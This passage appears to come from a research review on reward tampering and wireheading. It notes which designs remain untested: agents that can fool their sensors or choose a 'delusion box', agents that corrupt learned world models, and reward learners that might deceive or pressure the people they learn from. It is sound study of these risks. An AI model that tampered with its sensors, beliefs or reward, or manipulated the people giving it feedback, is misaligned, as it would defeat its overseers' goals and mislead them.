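None of these experiments tests Dewey's observation-utility agent in full. That would require an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, scores whole histories with its own fixed utility function and can fool its sensors. Metoyer's agents had a fixed function for their needs but didn't plan, and Majha's planners pursued a reward supplied by the environment. Ring and Orseau's prediction that a goal-seeking agent will prefer the delusion box therefore still rests on their argument.

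Hibbard's model-based utility function also lacks a realistic test, in which an agent learns a model from sensors it can corrupt and is then given a goal defined on that model. The tomato experiment comes closest, but the researchers supplied an accurate model. They tried a learned model only in the box-moving world, where the agent's observations were reliable. None of these experiments let an agent edit its beliefs, so the claims about how TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents treat their own models are also untested.

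Researchers have run only small tests of the designs that learn a reward function from people. They have tried the counterfactual method in a grid world and value reinforcement learning with 20 states, but neither agent learned from real people it could deceive or pressure. None of these experiments tested direct learning.
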